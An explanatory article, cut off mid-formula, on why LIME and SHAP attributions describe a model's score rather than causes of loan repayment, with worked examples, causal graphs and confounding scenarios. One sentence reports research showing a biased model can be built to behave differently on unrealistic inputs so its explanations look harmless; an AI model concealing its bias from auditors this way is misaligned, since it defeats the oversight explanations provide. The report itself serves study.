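# Why feature attributions such as LIME do not show what causes real-world outcomes

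## Loan models, associations and causes

Feature attribution methods, such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), explain a predictive model's output by giving each input a number for its part in a single prediction. People often read these numbers as statements about causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists examples from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It concludes that no standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. Lending decisions are a good example of why, because the variables are familiar.

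The lender starts with its records of past loans. Each row lists a borrower's age, income, length of credit history and existing debts on the day of the application. These input variables are the model's *features*. The last column holds the *label*, the value that the model learns to predict, such as 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower fell ninety days behind. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels closely, and the lender checks the fit on loans it kept out of training. For a new applicant, the model produces a *score*, here the predicted probability of repayment, say 0.62. The *outcome* is whether the borrower actually repays. It can differ from the label, because a borrower who fell ninety days behind and later repaid in full is still recorded as 0.

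This procedure does not depend on why anyone repaid. Standard predictive models merely exploit associations, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) write in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. A feature can improve the prediction whether it is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or neither.

An attribution method takes the finished model and one application and returns a short list of features with numbers beside them. For a 26-year-old applicant, one line of LIME's output might be:

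> age 30 or under: -0.20

Roughly, the model gives applications like this one a score about 0.20 lower when the age entry is 30 or under than when it is higher. (LIME gets the number by fitting a simple linear model to the scores of altered copies of the application.)

### Three questions behind one line

A reader can take that line as the answer to any of three questions.

(a) The model question is how the score changes if someone changes the age entered in the model. If the model is a function f and the application is a list of entries x, the score is f(x). The answer is the difference between f(x) with 26 in the age field and f(x) with, say, 45 there, with every other entry unchanged. A clerk can find it by entering each age and comparing the scores.

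(b) The association question is whether younger borrowers repay less often. Let Y be 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who does not, and let X be the borrower's age. The expected value of Y given that X equals x, written E[Y | X = x], is the average of Y among borrowers aged x. This average is the share of them who repay, which the lender can find by counting. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this sort of inference "simply descriptive statistics".

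(c) The causal question is whether repayment would change if the variable itself changed. The notation is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average of Y if some outside action set X to x for everybody. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes setting people's X to x from observing people whose X is already x. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales data alone cannot answer this, because customers may react to the new price differently from how they behaved when the price was high in the past.

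The answers can all differ. Take an invented population of 2,000 borrowers in which repayment depends only on whether the borrower has a steady job:

| | Steady job | No steady job | All |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Aged 30 or under | 95% of 400 repay | 75% of 600 repay | 83% of 1,000 repay |
| Over 30 | 95% of 800 repay | 75% of 200 repay | 91% of 1,000 repay |

Younger borrowers repay less often than older ones, by 8 percentage points, so age is associated with repayment. Whether age affects a model's score depends on what the lender records. Lender A records job status, and a model that fits its data well will output 0.95 or 0.75 depending on the job and ignore age, so changing the age entered does not change the score. Lender B does not record job status. Its model uses only age and outputs 0.83 for younger borrowers and 0.91 for older ones, so changing the age entered moves the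 score by 0.08. Both lenders have the same borrowers, who repay at the same rates.

The causal question remains open even with the full table. Perhaps people find steady work as they age, and today's young borrowers will repay at 91% once they are over 30. Or perhaps a recession permanently shut the 600 young borrowers without steady jobs out of steady work, while the other 400 will keep theirs, and the group will still repay at 83% when its members are fifty. (It is hard to define what "setting" a person's age means; here it means letting the years go by.) Either history would produce this table. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, explains that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations, so correlations alone are a poor basis for choosing which variables to adjust for.

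Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls a concept associational if an analyst can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables (a table like the one above), and causal if the distribution alone is not enough to define it. Correlation and regression are associational, and so, less obviously, is "controlling for" a variable. Influence, effect and confounding are causal. It follows, in Pearl's words, that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" which observational data cannot test, and a larger sample does not make the conclusion less sensitive to that assumption. Pearl also lists "attribution" as a causal concept, meaning holding one event responsible for another, and the shared word has probably added to the confusion about feature attributions.

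### Two outcomes for the same person

The definition of a causal effect is easier to follow with a variable that a lender can set, such as whether a borrower is enrolled in automatic monthly payments. For a particular borrower, let Y(1) be 1 if they would repay when enrolled and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be 1 if they would repay when not enrolled and 0 otherwise. These are the borrower's *potential outcomes*, and the causal effect of enrolment on that borrower is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is 1 if enrolment prevents a default, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it causes a default, perhaps because a withdrawal empties the account at a bad time.

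Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same borrower, because the borrower either enrols or doesn't. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Researchers can sometimes use data to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. This can differ from the difference in average outcomes between people who enrolled and people who did not. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with an invented population of twenty figures from Greek mythology. Seven of the thirteen who receive a heart transplant die (54%), as do three of the seven who don't (43%), so transplants seem dangerous. But because the population is invented, the book can list both potential outcomes for everyone. Ten of the twenty would die if all had the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people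 and save six others. This matters when explaining a single applicant's score, because even a perfect experiment measures an average effect, and an average of zero is compatible with large effects on particular people.

Where does the misleading gap come from? Holland writes it as a sum, for the case in which the effect is the same for everyone. In terms of automatic payments:

observed gap = average effect + ( E[Y(0) | enrolled] − E[Y(0) | not enrolled] )

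Suppose enrolment would raise the repayment rate by 3 points, both for borrowers who choose it and for those who don't. Suppose also that organised borrowers are the ones who choose it, and that 92% of them would have repaid anyway, compared with 84% of the rest. The lender's records then show a repayment rate of 95% for enrolled borrowers and 84% for the others. Enrolment caused 3 points of that 11-point gap, and the other 8 come from a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone enrolled.

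Randomisation removes the 8 points. If the lender flips a coin to decide whether each new borrower gets automatic payments, both groups will have about the same proportions of organised and disorganised people. Without automatic payments, both groups would have repaid at the same rate, apart from chance, so the remaining gap is an estimate of the average effect. The textbook's term for this is exchangeability, which means that the expected result would have been the same if staff had enrolled the other group by mistake. Pearl notes that the distribution of Y under do(X = x) is the distribution of the potential outcome at X = x. The normal way to measure it is a controlled experiment that randomises X, which a lender cannot do when X is age.

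### A small causal graph

Without an experiment, an analyst has to state what causes what. The usual device is a *causal graph*, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one variable to another stands for the assumption that the first causes the second. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a graph as a picture of the data-generating process, the story of how the variables came to have the values in the file. A small one for loans might be:

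```
age → steady job → repayment
age → repayment
steady job → approval ← guarantor
```

According to this graph, age affects whether people have steady work, which affects whether they repay. Age also affects repayment by some other route, perhaps through savings. Approval depends on having a steady job and a guarantor. The missing arrows are assumptions too, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains. There is no arrow from guarantor to repayment, so the graph rules out the possibility that borrowers repay more reliably because a relative would be liable for the debt. A critic may well doubt that, and can identify exactly which arrow should be added.

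A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. For example, age affects both having a steady job and repaying a loan. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, such as a steady job when age affects repayment through it. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, such as loan approval, which is affected by having a steady job and having a guarantor. A variable's role depends on which pair of variables an analyst is studying. Age is a confounder in a study of how jobs affect repayment, but it is the cause of interest if the analyst is studying the effect of age.

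The graph can also represent "do", which means setting a variable from outside. We erase the arrows that point into the variable and leave everything else alone. *Causality, mediation and time* describes this operation, which Pearl calls surgery. If a government handed out steady jobs by lottery, the arrow from age to steady job would disappear. People with and without steady jobs would then be of similar ages, so a difference in their repayment would be due to the jobs.

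### How far an attribution reaches

Attributions explain the model's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe the task as explaining f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between one score and the average score, by attributing it to the individual inputs. Both terms come from the model's outputs. The attributions can therefore change even when the people in the data do not, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured such a change by sorting numerical features into bins. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases and the model's ability to rank cases hardly changed, yet a large majority of cases had materially different SHAP attributions. LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in only two of six conditions, though this may be as much because that variation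 is large as because LIME is stable.

Sometimes an attribution also hints at an association. Lender A's model, which ignores age, gives a young applicant without a steady job a score of 0.75, while the average score is 0.87. SHAP divides the shortfall of 0.12 between age and job by revealing the two features one at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the changes. The result depends on how SHAP fills in a feature it has not yet revealed. If it draws the missing job status from the whole population, age gets 0 and job gets −0.12. If it draws the job status only from borrowers in her age group, revealing her age first lowers the expected score from 0.87 to 0.83, and revealing it second changes nothing, so age gets the average of −0.02 and job gets the remaining −0.10. In the terms of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the 0 is true to the model and the −0.02 is true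 to the data, and which one a user should want depends on the application. The −0.02 carries some information about young borrowers, but it is much smaller than the 8-point gap in their repayment.

An exact match with the evidence in the population requires more. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on loan default models, gives three conditions that are together sufficient. The model's probabilities must be the true ones, the method must average over missing features as they occur among people who share the known features, and it must average the probabilities before converting to log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). The paper's own attribution for explaining refusals meets neither condition on averaging, because it fills in the missing features from a reference applicant who passes and works in log odds throughout.

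Feature attributions are further from answering the causal question. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, compare what attributions and causal explanations describe. LIME and SHAP explain f(x) − f_base, the difference between the model's prediction for x and a reference prediction such as the average score, which does not include the outcome Y. A causal explanation concerns E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x], which does not include the model f and is the average difference that taking action a₁ rather than a₀ would make to the outcomes of people with profile x.

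An accurate model can give similar weights to features that cause the target and features that do not. Molnar and colleagues generated data from a causal graph they had designed and fitted a linear model with five features, which accounted for 94% of the variation in the target. Three of the features do not cause the target. Their weights were −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334, while the other two had weights of 0.329 and 0.323, so a reader without the graph could not identify the causes from the weights.

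The line "age 30 or under: -0.20" therefore describes how the model's score responds to the age entry. It is sometimes weak evidence about whether younger borrowers repay less often. Inferring the effect of age on repayment requires added assumptions about what causes what, and neither the model nor the attribution method provides them.

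## What LIME computes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain one prediction of any model. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case, so LIME fits a short linear formula that approximates the model there and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

LIME fits the formula to the model's scores for altered copies of the case. For a text, it makes each copy by removing some of the words. For tabular data, such as loan applications, the procedure is more complicated. The description below follows the default settings in the LIME documentation and in a copy of the source code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*.

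### From one application to 5,000

1. LIME cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of past applicants.
2. It makes 5,000 copies of the application. In each copy, and separately for each feature, it picks a bin at random and then draws a value inside that bin. (One of the 5,000 is the original, unaltered.)
3. It runs every copy through the model and records the score.
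4. It recodes every copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature that is still in the applicant's own bin and a 0 for each feature that has left it.
5. It weights the copies by closeness. A copy in which k features have left their bins gets the weight exp(−k / 2w²). Here w is the *kernel width*, which is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.
6. It fits a linear formula that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros, and reports up to ten of the weights.

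The last step minimises this quantity over the possible formulas g:

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the model's score, z′ is the row of ones and zeros, g(z′) is the formula's guess at the score, and π(z) is the closeness weight. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K features, which they chose with the lasso (a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero). The software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks large weights a little. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the default settings, reports that with 5,000 copies the shrinkage makes virtually no difference.

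This procedure does not use the record of who repaid. A regression on the lender's records would fit the outcome, whereas LIME's regression fits f(z), the model's own score, which Ribeiro and colleagues say is "used as a label for the explanation model". LIME does need the training data, but only for summaries of each column. A tutorial on nbviewer lists them: the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of a numerical feature, and the frequency of each value of a categorical one. The software also accepts the true labels as an optional input, although only some non-default ways of choosing the bins can use them. With the default quartiles, someone could scramble the repayment column after the lender had trained its model, and LIME would return the same explanations, because repayment affects them only through its effect on the model.

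The closeness weights also vary less than the word "local" suggests. Because the kernel width grows with the number of features, a copy that falls outside all of the applicant's bins still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the original. With ten features, the chance that a copy falls in all ten of the applicant's bins is about one in a million, so the 5,000 copies will almost never include one. A typical copy falls outside seven or eight of the ten bins, and most of the weights lie between 0.45 and 0.59. LIME's default explanation is therefore closer to a summary of the model over the whole range of applicants than to a description of how it behaves near one of them.

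### A worked example

Suppose the lender's model starts with a score of 0.60, adds 0.20 if the applicant is over 30, and adds 0.10 if income is above 40,000. The age quartiles are 30, 40 and 52, and the income quartiles are 28,000, 40,000 and 60,000. An applicant aged 27 who earns 45,000 gets only the income points, so her score is 0.70.

A few of the copies might look like this:

| Age | Income | Same age bin | Same income bin | Score | Weight |
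| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 27 (original) | 45,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 33,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 47 | 52,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 35 | 71,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 61 | 19,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

When LIME fits its formula to 5,000 such rows, it gives a weight of −0.20 to "age 30 or under" and about +0.067 to "income between 40,000 and 60,000". The age weight matches the model's rule, but the income weight is smaller than the 0.10 the model adds for an income like hers.

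The reason is the recoding in step 4. A zero in the income column means only that the copy's income is in one of the other three bins. The model adds nothing in two of those bins, and in the bin above 60,000 it adds the same 0.10 that she gets. The average over the other bins is (0 + 0 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.033, and the weight is her bin's contribution minus that average, 0.10 − 0.033 = 0.067. For age, the model adds 0.20 in each of the other three bins and nothing in hers, so the weight is 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. Garreau and von Luxburg give a general formula for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. When each contribution is constant within a bin, as here, the formula reduces to this subtraction, whatever the kernel width.

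The sizes of the weights can be misleading, as they are for an applicant aged 35 with the same income. The model adds 0.20 to her score for her age and 0.10 for her income. Her age bin is one of three that earn the 0.20, so her weight for age is 0.20 − (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.067. Her weight for income is also 0.067. LIME therefore reports the two features as equally important to her score, although her age adds twice as many points as her income.

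The weight also depends on the number of bins. The documentation offers deciles as an alternative to quartiles. With ten income bins, five of them above 40,000, the 27-year-old's weight for income falls to 0.10 − 0.40/9, or 0.056, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

### When the weights follow the model's slopes

A model's *gradient* is the list of its slopes, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes. People often describe a LIME weight as if it were such a slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies a slightly simplified LIME, with normally distributed data and with closeness measured by actual distance instead of by bins. It proves that the weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, so a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

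But the constant of proportionality can differ from one feature to the next. In one of their experiments, the model used two of its ten inputs, with slopes of 10 and −10. LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. LIME identified the right two features, but a reader would think one mattered nearly three times as much as the other. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight on the second feature disappeared, although its slope was still −10. They conclude that the size of a weight "should not be taken too much into account".

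Their analysis of the default version has a clearer formula. For a linear model, the weight on age is

slope × ( average age of copies in the applicant's bin − average of the same figure over the other bins )

The weight no longer depends on the kernel width, so the kernel width can't make it zero, but the bins still can. If an applicant is in the middle of five evenly spaced bins, her bin's average equals the average of the others, so the weight is zero however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a ten-feature linear model on evenly spread data. The weights were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all were close to zero with five.

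Most lenders use nonlinear models, for which LIME's weights are less closely linked to the gradient. In the worked example, the scoring rule has a slope of zero at age 27, because making the applicant 28 doesn't change the score, yet LIME's weight for age is −0.20. This difference is arguably an advantage, because models built from decision trees are flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between, and a list of zeros would explain nothing. Users who want slopes can turn off the bins in the software. Each weight is then a slope per standard deviation of the feature, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes.

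When binning is on, every applicant in the same set of bins gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the model's cut-off were at age 25 instead of 30, two applicants in the same bins, aged 24 and 27, would be on different sides of it, but LIME would still give them the same weight for age.

A harder problem comes from features that act together. Another invented model scores everyone at 0.60, except that applicants aged 30 or under who earn more than 60,000 get 0.80. A 27-year-old earning 20,000 scores 0.60, and at that income she would score 0.60 at any age. LIME still gives her age a weight of about +0.044, because some of the copies that keep her age bin have an income above 60,000 and so score 0.80. Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts of this kind when they ran LIME on a decision tree. A feature can get a sizeable weight even if the model's output is constant around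 the case, when the output is higher in another region that shares the case's bin for that feature. They also found, for a nonlinear model of wine quality, that changing the kernel width could turn a weight from negative to positive. They think the default width is reasonable, since the problem seems to occur mostly at small widths.

### Chance and impossible applicants

LIME draws its copies at random, so running it twice gives slightly different explanations. The chance error is only about 0.001 in the worked example, because the model has two features and follows simple rules, but it can be much larger in realistic models. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* ran LIME five times and SHAP three times on each of 120 people in census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which queried the model on 5,000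 copies per explanation, while SHAP used 1,500 combinations of features and averaged each over 40 people. Using more copies would make LIME more consistent, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove that its weights approach fixed values as the number of copies grows.

LIME picks each feature separately, so if age and length of credit history are correlated among real applicants, the copies won't reflect that, however many LIME draws. Some of them will be 22-year-olds with thirty years of credit history. The model's training data included no such person and nothing in its training constrained the score it would give one, but LIME's regression uses that score like any other. *Position* (2026), which argues that explaining AI is a causal problem, criticises LIME for this: because LIME ignores the causal graph that produced the inputs, it can describe the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic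 cases. Two models could give the same score to every real applicant and still get different explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this deliberately, by making a biased model behave differently on unrealistic inputs so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### SHAP uses a different comparison

SHAP compares the applicant's score with the average score. Kernel SHAP is one way of computing SHAP attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, presents Kernel SHAP as linear LIME with closeness weights chosen so that the regression returns Shapley values.

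For a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution has a simple formula:

attribution = coefficient × ( applicant's value − average value )

Suppose a model's score rises by 0.005 for each year of age and the average applicant is 41. SHAP gives an applicant aged 27 a value of 0.005 × (27 − 41) = −0.07 for age, and gives an applicant aged 41 zero. The 41-year-old would also get zero if the score rose by 0.05 a year, or if it fell with age. A zero from SHAP therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature, since the applicant may just have an average value for it. Janzing and colleagues, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard this as correct behaviour. If the question is why a score differs from the average, a feature at its average value contributes nothing to the difference.

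LIME gives different numbers for the same model. If the copies in the four age bins have average ages of 24, 35, 46 and 59, LIME's weight for age is −0.113 for the 27-year-old and +0.033 for the 41-year-old. In the earlier example, where the score depends on thresholds, the average score is 0.80 and SHAP gives the applicant −0.15 for age and +0.05 for income. The effect of her income on her score therefore has three defensible values: 0.10 from the model's rule, compared with a low income; 0.067 from LIME, compared with the other bins; and 0.05 from SHAP, compared with the average applicant.

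None of these comparisons is a mistake, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which one produced it. The choice matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that tested six attribution methods on four tasks. The typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically.

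### An experiment on the model

There is a good case for describing attributions in causal terms. When a clerk changes the age entry from 27 to 45 and leaves everything else alone, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Only the new entry can have raised it, and there is no confounding because the clerk chose the value. The clerk can also restore the original entry and check the old score. This gets around Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, because anyone with access to the model can see the same application scored with both ages. They get an exact effect for one individual, which even a perfect randomised trial on people cannot provide.

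LIME's weights in the worked example are the average results of such experiments. Moving the applicant's income into each of the other three bins lowers her score by 0.10, 0.10 and 0, an average of 0.067. The claim that her income raised her score is therefore causal and true.

Janzing and colleagues make this argument formally. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal. An experiment on the model breaks the link between them, so that the age field contains 45 while the applicant is still 27. The only causal knowledge the experiment requires is that inputs determine outputs, which is true by construction. It doesn't require knowing how age, income and repayment affect each other, and it can't show how they do. Janzing and colleagues add in a footnote that the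 output is "not a property of the external world".

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. One of the words behind its predictions was "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. Deleting the word can change the classifier's output, but it doesn't change what the writer believes. Ribeiro and colleagues took the explanation as evidence that the classifier was untrustworthy. A weight on age also describes only the model's behavior, but it is easier to mistake for a real-world cause because a causal story about young borrowers sounds plausible.

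### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

The experiment is simple when the clerk changes one entry, but SHAP also has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. The example of Lender A showed that its attributions depend on where those values come from. The *marginal* or "interventional" method draws them from the whole population, while the *conditional* or "observational" method draws them from people who share the known features. Researchers disagree about which to use. The two methods give the same attributions if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, but features in loan data rarely are.

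Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal method with an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a lender records whether applicants own a home and whether they pay property tax, and half of them do both while the other half do neither. The model gives homeowners a score of 1 and everyone else 0, without using the tax entry. A homeowner's score is therefore 0.5 above average. The marginal method assigns the whole 0.5 to owning a home, while the conditional method assigns 0.25 to each feature, because anyone who pays the tax also owns a home. If an attribution is supposed to describe how the inputs affect the output, the 0.25 for the tax entry is wrong, because changing that entry would not change the score.

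The paper that introduced SHAP proposed the conditional method and used the marginal one only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal method gives the right quantity, and they warned others against "improving" the approximation.

The marginal method breaks the link between the features it keeps and the features it draws, so it scores people who pay property tax but own no home. It does keep the links among the features it draws together, while LIME breaks them all. Critics object that the marginal method evaluates the model on impossible data points. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on the application, and they support this view by comparing the two methods on two datasets.

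They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. They then ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values and set up to ten features to the population average, one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This supports using it to explain a lender's model, but the test was almost certain to favor the marginal method because, for a linear model, the marginal ranking puts first whichever feature would move the prediction most when set to its average. The test also measured only the model's predictions, not whether any borrower became less likely to default, and applicants cannot change some features, such as age.

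The other dataset contained the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, trained a lasso model to predict it, and checked how many of the 40 each method ranked highly. The conditional method ranked more of them highly. When several genes are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the conditional method attributes some importance to the dropped genes. Chen and colleagues got similar results by applying the marginal method to a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

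This result comes closest to showing that an attribution can find real causes, but it depended on a favourable set-up. The measured genes included every cause of the response apart from random noise, and the response affected none of them. The conditional method is "true to the data" in the sense that it reflects correlations, so it gives credit to whatever is correlated with a useful feature, whether or not it is a cause. In another of their examples, the method gave body mass index some of the credit in a model of mortality that did not use it. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model still relies on age indirectly after the lender has removed the age field.

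*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". For an applicant who wants to know why a particular model gave her the score it did, the marginal method seems better, because it gives no credit to entries that the model ignores. The name "interventional" is misleading, though, because the method changes the entries in the form without changing anything about the applicant.

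Suppose the 27-year-old wants to know what her score will be at 45. Setting the age entry to 45 leaves her with the income and credit history of a 27-year-old, and drawing her other features from the whole population gives her those of a random applicant. The conditional method would draw them from people who are 45 today, but those people may have started work in a better decade, and she may never earn what they earn. To forecast her score, we need assumptions about how ageing will change her income and savings, which is the kind of information that causal Shapley values take from a causal graph. Even with those assumptions, we would be forecasting only her score, not whether she repays.

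## From a model weight to a cause: the premises and confounding

Suppose a lender records whether each borrower uses automatic monthly payments, and LIME gives "automatic payment: yes" a weight of +0.20. A manager concludes that enrolling more borrowers would raise their chance of repaying by about 20 percentage points. The manager may be right, but the weight describes the model's score, and inferring from it what borrowers would do requires four premises.

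Let X be 1 if a borrower uses automatic payment and 0 otherwise. Let Z be the rest of the application, with particular entries z. L is the label, Y is whether the borrower repays, and w is the weight.

1. The attribution is faithful to the model: w = f(1, z) − f(0, z).
2. The model matches the true average of the label: f(x, z) = E[L | X = x, Z = z].
3. The label is the outcome of interest: L = Y.
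4. The association equals the causal effect: E[Y | X = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | X = 0, Z = z] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = z].

If all four premises hold, substituting each into the next gives w = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = z], the average effect of automatic payment on borrowers with this profile. If some fail, the weight differs from the effect by the sum of the resulting errors. A false premise removes the reason for believing the manager's claim, though the claim could still be true because errors can cancel.

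Research on explanation methods is mostly about premise 1. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in this field generally means an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

### The attribution, the model and the label

Premise 1 often fails because people misread the units. Sarpong and Commey found applied papers that claimed, without support, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the earlier example, the score rose by 0.005 for each year of age, and a 27-year-old's SHAP attribution for age was −0.07. Another year would raise her score by 0.005, not lower it by 0.07.

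Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues on integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a line from a reference input to the actual one. Switching the reference from all zeros to the average input could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. Sarpong and Commey regard this as correct behaviour, as long as researchers state which reference they used.

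These problems are small for a yes/no entry such as automatic payment, because there is only one other value to compare with. In an additive model, LIME's weight for the entry is the difference between the model's scores for the two values, apart from a little shrinkage.

Premise 2 can fail even when the model ranks borrowers perfectly. Suppose 90% of borrowers with automatic payment repay and 70% of the others do, with equal numbers in each group. Defaults are a fifth of the loans, so the lender's analysts give them extra weight in training until they count as much as the repaid loans, a common practice when one outcome is rare. This divides the model's predicted odds of repayment by four. The model outputs 0.69 for borrowers with automatic payment and 0.37 for the others, so LIME's weight is 0.32, while the gap in actual repayment is still 0.20.

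Accurate models can also give conflicting results. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars, then plotted how the predictions changed with a car's acceleration. The models produced different trends, at most one of which can match the true averages. A lender can still make progress on premise 2 by comparing scores with repayment on loans it kept out of training, and more loans will help.

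Premise 3 fails when the label records something other than repayment, such as falling ninety days behind. In the rest of this section, we assume that the label is right, the model is perfect and the attribution is exact.

### Three worlds with the same records

Half of a lender's borrowers use automatic payment. Of these, 90% repay, compared with 70% of the others. The lender records nothing else, so a perfect model outputs 0.90 for users and 0.70 for everyone else, and LIME gives automatic payment a weight of +0.20 for a user. Here are three ways the records could have come about:

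| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Users with a steady income | makes no difference | 87.5% | 94% |
| Others with a steady income | makes no difference | 37.5% | 44% |
| Repayment with a steady income | 90% with automatic payment, 70% without | 95% either way | 93% with automatic payment, 98% without |
| Repayment without a steady income | 90% with automatic payment, 70% without | 55% either way | 43% with automatic payment, 48% without |
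| Effect of automatic payment | +0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |

In World 1, automatic payment works as the manager thinks, perhaps because people forget due dates. In World 2, it has no effect on repayment, but people with a steady income, which the lender doesn't record, are more likely both to sign up and to repay. In World 3, it makes people somewhat less likely to repay, but those who use it are such reliable borrowers that they still repay more often than those who don't.

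Repayment rates are the same in all three worlds. In World 2, the rate is 0.875 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.55 = 0.90 for users and 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.55 = 0.70 for the others. In World 3, it is 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.43 = 0.90 for users and 0.44 × 0.98 + 0.56 × 0.48 = 0.70 for the others.

At present, 80% of all borrowers repay in every world. If the lender enrolled everybody, that figure would rise to 90% in World 1, stay at 80% in World 2 and fall to 77.5% in World 3.

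This proves that the data cannot establish premise 4. Three numbers describe everything in the records: the share of borrowers who use automatic payment (50%) and the two repayment rates (90% and 70%). These numbers are the same in all three worlds, so any procedure that uses only the records must return the same answer in each. That answer is wrong in at least two of them.

Data on more loans would only make the three numbers more precise. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 5 points with 1,000 borrowers and about 0.15 points with a million. The lender can become very sure of the gap, but the effect could still be −5 points.

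A better explainer doesn't help either, because LIME's description of this model is already correct. A model that people can read directly, such as a short formula, would contain the same +0.20.

The records rule out some average effects. They show how often users repay with automatic payment and how often non-users repay without it, but not how often users would repay without it or non-users would repay with it. If every non-user would repay with it and no user would repay without it, the average effect is +0.60. At the opposite extreme, it is −0.40. Without further assumptions, any average effect between those limits fits the records, so the effect could be positive or negative.

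The example is typical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost every causal model, observational data leave some questions about interventions open. They use "almost every" in the technical sense that the exceptions require such exact coincidences that a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. Bareinboim and colleagues connect the result to an old saying in the field, "no causes-in, no causes-out". *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on the theorem and studies how far an analyst must go beyond the observed data to settle such questions.

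Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data, but *Position* notes that they rely on assumptions such as causal sufficiency, which means that no common cause is missing from the data. World 1 satisfies that assumption and Worlds 2 and 3 do not, so a lender who adopted it would be ruling out Worlds 2 and 3 by assumption.

Knowledge from outside the file could help. For example, the lender's staff may know that the sign-up page requires a regular salary, which would make World 1 hard to believe.

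### How a confounder changes the slope

A short formula shows how much a missing confounder distorts the result. Let U be 1 for a borrower with a steady income and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

Y = a + bX + cU + e

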